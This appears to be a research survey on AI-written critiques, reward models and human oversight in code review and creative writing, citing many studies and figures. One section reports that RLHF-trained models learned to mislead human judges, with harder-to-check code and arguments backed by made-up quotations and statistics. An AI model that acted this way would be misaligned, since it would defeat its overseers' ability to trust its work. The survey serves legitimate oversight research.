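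*Critique-Coder* (2025) tested whether critique practice still helps a model that also trains with outcome rewards. The model earns rewards for solving programming problems and for correctly judging other solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the model never practised writing the programs that the test required. Training on critiques seems to work better than training on copied answers, but it doesn't replace practice at solving problems with automatically checked answers.

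### What can a person add to an automatic check?

Tests can check thousands of programs an hour, so a person who only confirms their results adds little. But someone has to decide what the tests should require. A test can confirm that the averaging function from the beginning returns 0 for an empty list, but it can't determine whether the user would have preferred an error message.

In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly tell it to use them all. It covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-critique, which included a search for missing ones. When the researchers put the requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8%, and self-critique then lowered it to 75.1%. The critique had helped only because it supplied an instruction that belonged in the original prompt.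 A person who notices such a gap can add the instruction once and improve every later answer.

The checks can also be wrong. Xie and colleagues reduced 26,443 programming problems to 18,820 by removing those that had malformed tests or might overlap with their evaluation. The annotators for *CriticEval* found incorrect reference solutions in existing mathematics and programming datasets. A faulty test can reward wrong programs, and the critiques that lead to them, every time the problem comes up in training. Correcting the test improves the feedback on all of those attempts, while a critique of one program improves only the feedback on that program.

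Automatic checks can also pass an answer whose reasoning is wrong. Huang and colleagues give an example of successful self-correction in which Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and each bag costs \$2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave \$18. Its critique claimed that the 0.75 figure was the mistake, although the problem states that figure. It then multiplied 16 by three quarters and got the right answer, \$24. An automatic check would accept this revision, and a critic trained like that of Xie and colleagues would earn the full reward for the false critique, whereas a person who read the critique could reject it.

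People also miss things when they write critiques. In *CriticEval*, GPT-4 gave annotators' critiques an average score of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for its own. This comparison favours GPT-4, which was the judge and had also drafted the reference critiques. But the annotators' critiques did leave out more errors and suggestions, while GPT-4's more often criticised something correct. The annotators were better at correcting mathematics and programming answers, getting 75.7% right compared with GPT-4's 69.7%.

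## What kind of feedback helps in open-ended writing?

Stories can't be tested by running them, as code can, so their quality depends on what readers think, and readers disagree. Readers can also choose the better of two stories without being able to say why, which is a problem for critiques in particular because a critique has to give a reason.

### How much of taste can people put into words?

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including code, news and short stories, with records of how people had received them, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions. One task was to predict which stories on a Reddit writing forum got the most upvotes. They compared three predictors:

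1. The first uses only programs. One program estimates the shape of a story's plot from its paragraphing and the density of its verbs.
2. The second adds criteria written in words, such as whether "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model with 31 billion parameters marks each story against each criterion.
3. The third, the full model, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the texts and their outcomes. It can use any pattern in the text, whether or not anyone can describe it.

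Their measure was AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that words can capture is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

In predicting story upvotes, the programs scored 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The programs therefore captured 37% of the preference that the full model could predict, and the written criteria captured 57%, leaving 43% that the criteria missed.

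Adding more criteria would probably not close the gap with the full model. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. The full model might also have learned things that have little to do with taste, such as when a story appeared. After the team subtracted the effects of 70 such features, the full model's AUC fell to 0.737, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

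The unstated share varied a lot between fields:

| Field | Predictable preference that written criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | 39% |
| Academic peer review | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Programming | 14% |
| Public comments on regulations | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

The 39% figure for creative writing averages two measures of popularity, story upvotes and the follower counts of online serials. On a yearly list of very short fiction chosen by guest editors, the criteria did as well as the full model, though neither predicted the editors' choices well. Across fields, the unstated share tended to be larger when more people were judging. The figure is therefore better evidence about popular taste than about literary quality.

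Spangher and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state. Their criteria came from language models and existing guidelines and rubrics. No expert wrote any for the study, and an experienced editor might have captured more.

Using a larger judge did not close the gap either. On story upvotes, with a smaller set of 45 criteria, the AUC was 0.619 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.660 with a 31-billion-parameter one. On three other tasks, changing the judge made a difference of about 0.03 or less. The difference was about 0.07 on joke upvotes, but the team had developed those criteria using the largest judge, which may have favoured that judge.

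These differences are small compared with the gap, but large compared with what the written criteria added. Programs alone reached 0.612 on the stories, so the criteria added 0.007 with the small judge and 0.048 with the large one. The judges came from different model families, so size may not be the only cause.

### What this means for critiques

Critics can convey only what they can put into words, so critiques of stories may leave out much of what a model could learn about crowd taste from votes. The 43% is not a strict limit, because the criteria were general rules applied to every story, while a critique can point to a specific problem, such as a twist that comes a page too early. Two annotators looked at texts that scored highly with the full model but not on the criteria. They could often name what these texts had in common, such as clear writing, a surprise or a new idea, but found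 it hard to explain further.

Feedback that contains only part of the relevant information can still be very useful. In CriticEval, human-annotated critiques raised the scores of corrected answers outside mathematics and programming from 5.2 to 7.1 out of 10.

A greater risk is that stated criteria steer a learner towards a different kind of story. Spangher and colleagues had three language models write stories and ranked the stories with both predictors. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

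No readers voted on these generated stories, so the rankings alone can't show which predictor was right. On stories written by people, the full model was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the criteria at picking one that the crowd had favoured.

### Can reward models predict which story readers will choose?

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from the same Reddit forum. They used a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later, because earlier posts have more time to collect votes. They trained on 43,827 pairs and tested on 2,480 newer ones.

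| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model that scores each story | 78% |
| Model trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Model trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Best untrained judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| Small untrained open models | 56–60% |

The trained model was less accurate when it explained its choice before making it, which fits the idea that part of the preference is hard to put into words. But GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations the model learned from, and better ones might have helped.

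The effect of size depended on the method. Models trained to answer "A" or "B" directly were about as accurate at 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as at larger sizes. Models trained to explain before answering were less accurate at small sizes but improved steadily with size, up to 74%. Untrained judges also improved with size.

Selecting the data carefully helped more than having more of it. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.03 million loosely filtered pairs levelled off at 70%, lower than the same model reached when trained on the selected pairs.

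Reward models trained on general preferences do much worse. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with factual or grammatical errors, and trained annotators scored the rest for creativity and style. On average, four ordinary reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, and 14 untrained judges did so 53.9% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that current preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors. But these annotators may simply have liked different things from the people whose preferences trained the reward models.

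The paper also reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before judging, but this is the English score of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The three reasoning reward models averaged about 65% across both languages. The variation between genres is also less dramatic than it looks, because one model's 18% on Chinese poetry and another's 82% probably mean 2 and 9 correct out of 11 pairs.

An ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 51.2% in Chinese, compared with 52.0% for one with 8 billion. The 27-billion-parameter model's English results are almost identical to those of an unrelated model, probably because of a copying error, so only the Chinese comparison is usable. Of two related reasoning models, the one with 14 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 7 billion, scoring 62.6% compared with 50.3% in Chinese and 62.5% compared with 56.8% in English.

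In these few comparisons, greater size helped models that put their judgment into words but made little difference for models that judged directly. This agrees with the finding that larger judges benefit more from written criteria. In *LitBench*, however, explaining first was still worse than judging directly, even at the largest size.

### Edits as feedback

Writers may be able to fix a sentence even when they can't say what is wrong with it. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited. Each edit supplies a preference for the new version and shows which words changed. The collection also includes a quality score for each version.

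They trained reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested them on five sets of comparisons. Experts judged the first four sets and ordinary users judged the last. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | AI or human | Long stories | Edited AI text | Two human writers | Crowd votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained on edits | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
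| Llama 70B, trained on edits | 88.1 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 35.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama 70B, edits and written reasons | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| o3, untrained | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

The averages are inflated for models that can recognise AI-written text, because the human text is the better one in the first set. A commercial AI detector averaged 65.0% with no training on quality. The small model averages 67.9% without the first set.

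The small model's lead over Llama is weak evidence about the effect of model size because the team trained all of the small model's weights but only a small set of added weights for Llama.

Written reasons raised Llama's average by 12.6 points, whereas explanations lowered accuracy in *LitBench*. One difference is that Llama had only 1,000 edited paragraphs to learn from, while the *LitBench* models had over 40,000 pairs. Ye and colleagues found something similar for general preferences, where critiques helped a lot with 5,000 pairs but little with 200,000. Most of Llama's gain came from the long stories, a set of only 144 pairs, and its gain on edited AI text was just 3 points.

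Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the edits to improve new drafts. A model trained on the experts' changes found and rewrote weak phrases in each draft, producing 20 edited versions, and the small reward model picked one. Nine professional writers ranked this pick against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit, with 1 as the best rank. The average ranks were 1.58 for the pick, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Editing alone therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits.

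Experts also agreed with the reward model more often when it was more confident. An individual expert agreed with it 55% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, and about 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

### Training with written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a text. Like a critique it consists of words, but its author writes it before seeing the answer, so it can't point to a particular weak sentence. *Writer-R1* (2026) creates a separate rubric for every writing request:

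1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lists the qualities that matter for the request, merges overlapping ones and turns them into a rubric.
2. For about 15,000 requests, the same model writes five texts, marks them with the rubric and keeps the best.
3. The learner trains on these texts with the rubric in view, and then continues with reinforcement learning on other requests.
4. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to write rubrics from requests alone.

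One model thus sets the standard, writes the examples and grades them. If its taste is poor, none of these steps would correct it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta instead align the rubrics with human experts before using them in reinforcement learning.

*R2-Write* (2026) rewards a learner for finding and revising flaws in its own drafts. The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0, \\ R_a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

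The reward $R_a$ is 1 if a judge prefers the finished text to a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. $R_p$ rewards revision steps that pass separate checks, including one on the flaw found and one on the change made. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. If the finished text loses, the learner gets no reward for its revisions, so it can't earn reward for good criticism alone.

On WritingBench, an 8-billion-parameter learner scored 82.2 with *R2-Write* and 78.4 with ordinary reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is with a learner that first imitated another model's reasoning, which scored 80.2, because the *R2-Write* learner was also fine-tuned first. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter learner scored 74.5, so doubling the learner's size raised the score about as much as switching to *R2-Write* did. WritingBench uses AI judges that mark against written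 criteria, so a method that trains for such criteria could score well without pleasing readers more.

### Length, style and sameness

One well-known side effect of preference training on prose is a bias towards length. In the Reddit data, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, and a reward model trained on such pairs strongly favoured longer stories. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. *UniCreative* (2026) has the reward model compare two texts instead of scoring each alone, and argues that this reduces the advantage of length.

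Larger reward models seem to be less biased by answer length. In WorldPM, the link between an answer's length and its score weakened as models grew, though it did not disappear. The *LitBench* experiment with unbalanced pairs used only one model size.

AI judges can also reward the style of AI writing. In one example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. In their comparisons between human and AI writing, GPT-4o chose the human text only 7.5% of the time, while the later model o3 chose it 67.7% of the time. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so we can't attribute the improvement to scale. Developers who replace human overseers with a judge that favors AI writing may be training models to sound more like AI.

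The third side effect is a loss of variety, which follows from the training objective. Suppose a learner uses four kinds of opening equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a point above the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of readers would choose this opening over any one of the rest. The ideal learner uses it 48% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$, even though 27% of readers would prefer any given alternative. A more accurate reward model doesn't solve this, because training still targets the average reader's preferences.

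AI help may also make different people's writing more alike. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models helped people produce more detailed ideas but made those ideas more similar from person to person. The writing studies described here compared model sizes on accuracy or quality scores, not variety, so it remains unclear whether this loss of variety grows or shrinks with model size.

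### Are human preferences essential here, or too noisy?

Human preferences arguably matter more in writing than anywhere else. Programs and written criteria did not capture 43% of the predictable preference in story votes. In *LitBench*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on readers' choices beat every untrained judge, including much more capable models. Spangher and colleagues' full model was still improving at about 77,000 stories, gaining roughly 0.03 in AUC each time the data doubled.

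The evidence against this is that larger models have learned little more from these preferences than small ones have. Direct judges in *LitBench* barely improved with size, WorldPM's results on subjective tests were flat before the team controlled for style, and Hou and colleagues' larger reward model did worse on general chat. No judge reached 60% on the crowd votes in the table above.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all human preferences as equally noisy. A vote on a chat website usually records one visitor's choice, while a Reddit story's score combines many readers' votes and so averages out some of their differences. The evidence on size also concerns reward models, not learners. A small reward model may be able to capture the information in a set of votes, but those votes could still be very valuable to a large learner. To test this, researchers would have to train learners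 of several sizes on the same readers' choices and ask readers to compare the results.

Measuring the noise directly requires several judgments of the same text, which peer review provides. Spangher and colleagues found that the scores of a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted its acceptance with an AUC of 0.88, while their best model reached 0.78 from the text. This suggests that noise isn't limiting the model there, although the comparison favours the reviewers, whose scores feed into the decision. For the Reddit stories they had only vote totals, so they could not estimate how far above 0.79 a perfect judge could score.

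## Do AI-written critiques help people judge AI answers?

A critic can improve preference feedback by pointing out flaws to the person who judges the answers, without any change to the reward model. This works only if the person can tell a true criticism from a false one and keeps looking for flaws the critic missed.

### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages of about 1,500 to 3,000 words. Their best model wrote one summary for each question. A person wrote two more, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. For each kind of summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques by the same model. A different labeller handled each of these six conditions, so nobody judged the same passage twice.

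Labellers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for labellers working alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labellers with critiques also found more serious ones. In an earlier trial, the number of flaws found per summary rose from 0.74 without help to 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. The work took about six minutes in each case.

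These counts don't show that the labellers judged better, because a labeller who believed everything the model wrote would also report more flaws. Labellers could adopt a critique by pressing a button, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. The deliberately misleading summaries avoid this problem. Their writers had described the flaw they planted, and a labeller got credit only for finding that flaw, so accepting false critiques could not raise the success rate. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without, each figure with a margin of five points.

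The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws labellers reported were real. They accepted 71% of those reported with help from critiques and 73% of those reported without it, so the critiques hardly affected how reliable each report was. But labellers reported more flaws in total when they had critiques. The number of real ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that false ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

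Critiques were less useful for choosing between answers, which is what preference feedback requires. In an early experiment, the team treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made individual labellers significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques made them only slightly more accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance.

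### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a GPT-4 model to criticise code and called it CriticGPT. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and describes it. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether a critique catches the bug, misses other serious problems, makes trivial complaints or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
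3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score highly.

In one example, a function should return a list of $n$ separate empty lists. The contractor changed `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but puts the same list in all $n$ positions, so a change to that list appears in every position.

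CriticGPT therefore learned to write critiques from preference feedback. The planted bugs made this feedback more reliable, because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and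 partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

CriticGPT also invented problems and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more comments catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

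A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which miss less and invent more.

In the combined condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's. The contractors lowered the rate of invented problems, and at the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than any setting of the model alone. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

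### Critic training compared with a larger model

McAleese and colleagues also trained smaller critics, starting from models with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs, and so did critics trained on the contractors' preferences. The team estimates that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few bugs as the trained critic.

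This estimate extends the trend well beyond the largest model tested, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which resemble the critic's training data. On ChatGPT's own bugs, CriticGPT without the search over 28 candidates could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It still beat a version of ChatGPT with a similar but smaller amount of fine-tuning. Critic training therefore helped on natural bugs too, but probably less than the factor of 30 suggests.

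A harder test used competition programming problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs passed all the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. The team had sampled ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems this hard, but gave the contractors only one critique of each program. The team suspects that this difference in computation explains the failure, since the critic could not find the bugs.

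### How training for approval hides mistakes

People created the planted bugs and summary flaws. A learner's own mistakes can be harder to spot, because training with human feedback rewards any answer the overseer approves of, including a wrong one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two 7-billion-parameter learners. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

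People judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of the reading questions had three minutes per question. The ten programming judges, all students with experience in Python, had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. The table shows the results for three rewards.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Judges' error rate |
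|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the learners' answers were hardly more likely to be correct, yet people approved more of them. In the first row, judges choosing between two options were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained learner's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

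The programming reward shows how this can happen without an intention to deceive. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the learner for passing the two simplest tests. The averaging function that crashes on an empty list would earn the full reward if both tests used ordinary lists. Training with this reward favours programs that work in the cases people usually check, whether or not they work in other cases.

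On one problem, the trained learner's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier learner's program passed 58%, and judges could easily find its error because it was better organised. After training, the learner's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so judges relied more on their own tests. In the reading task, the earlier learner often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. The trained learner argued more consistently and supported its answers with convincing quotations and statistics, some of them made up.

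These results come from small learners and from judges who had little time. The programming reward also only approximated human judgment, though its correlation with the judges' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between the judges themselves (0.63).

### Would critiques repair this?

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the learners for being correct, the learners became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Critiques should therefore help to the extent that they make people's judgments more accurate. For example, a critic could check a quotation against the passage or suggest a test with an unusual input.

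ChatGPT's training data provides some evidence that AI critics can find mistakes in answers people have already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. These answers also had no planted flaws to check the contractors' judgments against, so the contractors may simply have believed the critic.

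But training can undo part of the benefit, because mistakes the critic doesn't explain go unpenalised and make up a growing share of those that remain. The critic would have to keep improving as the learner changed. The experiment with competition programs shows that even a critic as large as GPT-4 can fail to help on hard problems.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could also introduce new, consistent errors into the labels. The direct test would be to train one learner on judgments made with critiques and another on judgments made without them, then compare the two, but they considered this too expensive. Wen and colleagues note that most research on helping overseers has not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, and name the Saunders experiment as an exception.

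### Developers look where the critic points

In ordinary code review, too, the critic can miss flaws. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing planted problems. Some developers started from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last kind themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

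| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with 50%, because they mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had pointed out and added few planted problems of their own. The total would have been about 70% if they had searched as well as developers working alone and had found problems independently of GPT-4. Some of the shortfall is probably overlap, since developers and GPT-4 tend to find the same easy problems. But developers who started from GPT-4's review also commented on fewer different lines across all reviews, 371 compared with 484 for those without help.

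Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and their reviews were longer, but most of the additional issues had low severity. GPT-4 missed some serious issues, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the developer finishes a first inspection. The study was small, and the differences in time were not statistically significant.

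In a field experiment at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred starting with an AI review over asking an AI questions as they went along, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more bugs.

### When does a person plus an AI beat both?

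These studies usually compare people who have AI help with people working alone, a baseline that is easy to beat if the AI is better than the person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) instead compared combinations of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. They collected 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in which the person almost always made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. To combine results from different measures, they expressed each difference in standard deviations.

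On average, the combination of a person and an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI's advice. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. The AI systems in these experiments are old, but the pattern suggests that as models improve, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy more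 often than raise it.

One way around this is to give people only the cases where they are likely to do better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI system searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched it. The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence.

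The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people's votes were right 71.3% of the time. If people judge a share $s$ of the cases, and on those cases their accuracy is $h$ and the AI's is $m$, overall accuracy changes by

$$s(h - m) = 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, removing 13% of the AI's errors. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new ones. The formula also shows why people can add less as models improve. As the AI's confidence rises, fewer cases fall below any given threshold, and people help on those cases only if they are more accurate than the AI.

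### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested which kind of help made people more accurate on these difficult sentences. Different groups saw different parts of the AI's work, such as web pages and quotations, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, or its confidence. The reasoning and verdict together closely resemble a critique.

People who saw both the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, with about 85% accuracy compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so they gained little overall. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5% without help). This was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Showing people two opposing arguments,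 one for each verdict, didn't help.

When several people voted after seeing the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, removing 29% of the AI's errors. But some of these people had taken part before and may have improved with practice. In a later round, practised raters working without help were 82.7% accurate individually, and giving them the cases where the AI was least confident brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

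Two other studies suggest the same thing. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Both retrieved passages and AI explanations made them faster, but the explanations led them to trust the AI too much and made them less accurate, especially when the answers were long. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on a single AI critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers' scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range would be expected if the critique had anchored their judgment, but ratings of one paper are very little evidence.

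A critique that points to a specific, checkable fault, such as a failing test or a sentence in the passage that contradicts the summary, is more like evidence than a verdict. The flaws planted in the Saunders experiment were specific and checkable, which may be why critiques helped there.

### Which people still add accuracy?

People can sometimes improve on a model even when they would do worse than it on their own. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied misleading answers, gave graduates exam questions too hard for most of them. The graduates saw two answers by a Qwen2.5 model and chose a final answer. In another condition, they also saw two critiques of those answers by the same model. The last column shows how the model did given the same answers and critiques.

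| Test and model size | Person alone | Model alone | Person with answers | Person with answers and critiques | Model with answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.8 |

People with both answers and critiques beat the model given the same material by 2 to 6 points. This goes against the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the evidence is limited. The human scores are consistent with 64 questions per test, so the critiques added only two, one and five correct answers in the three rows. The larger model's critiques did not help more than the smaller one's. Adding critiques of the earlier critiques lowered people's accuracy in all three cases. The work was also slow, at around 20 minutes per question.

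In fact-checking, people without special training still improved accuracy on claims the AI was unsure about, and they got better with practice. In code review, experienced contractors helped little in finding bugs but removed false criticisms. The developers in the Tufano study could find planted problems as well as GPT-4 could, but they mostly lost that ability when they saw its review first.

Specialists may have more to add in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had clinicians and leading AI models compare the same answers to real clinical questions. The AI judges generally agreed with the clinicians on the best system but ranked the others differently and reported larger differences between systems than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the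 clinicians' (−0.2). The study used the clinicians' ratings as the standard, so it shows that AI judges can't yet replace clinicians but doesn't measure how often the clinicians were right.

When experts disagree, adding another expert may not help much. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58%. With so few pairs, the judge's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The judge also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. On a task like this, a single expert's preference is a weak check on an AI judge, and a panel's vote is a better one.

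## Can a weaker overseer still improve a stronger model?

Some of the people described in the last section were already weaker than the models they judged, and more human overseers will be as models improve. Their feedback may still improve the models, or it may mostly pass on their own mistakes.

### Small models as stand-ins for people

Whether a weaker overseer can improve a stronger model is hard to test with real people, because when a task is too difficult for anyone to judge reliably, researchers lack the correct answers needed to measure the result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) avoided this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having a small model oversee a large one on tasks with known answers. They could then measure how much the overseer's errors mattered, and widen the gap in ability by choosing a different pair of models. The experiments were also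 quick because they needed no human labellers.

Their procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak overseer.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the learner, on the overseer's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

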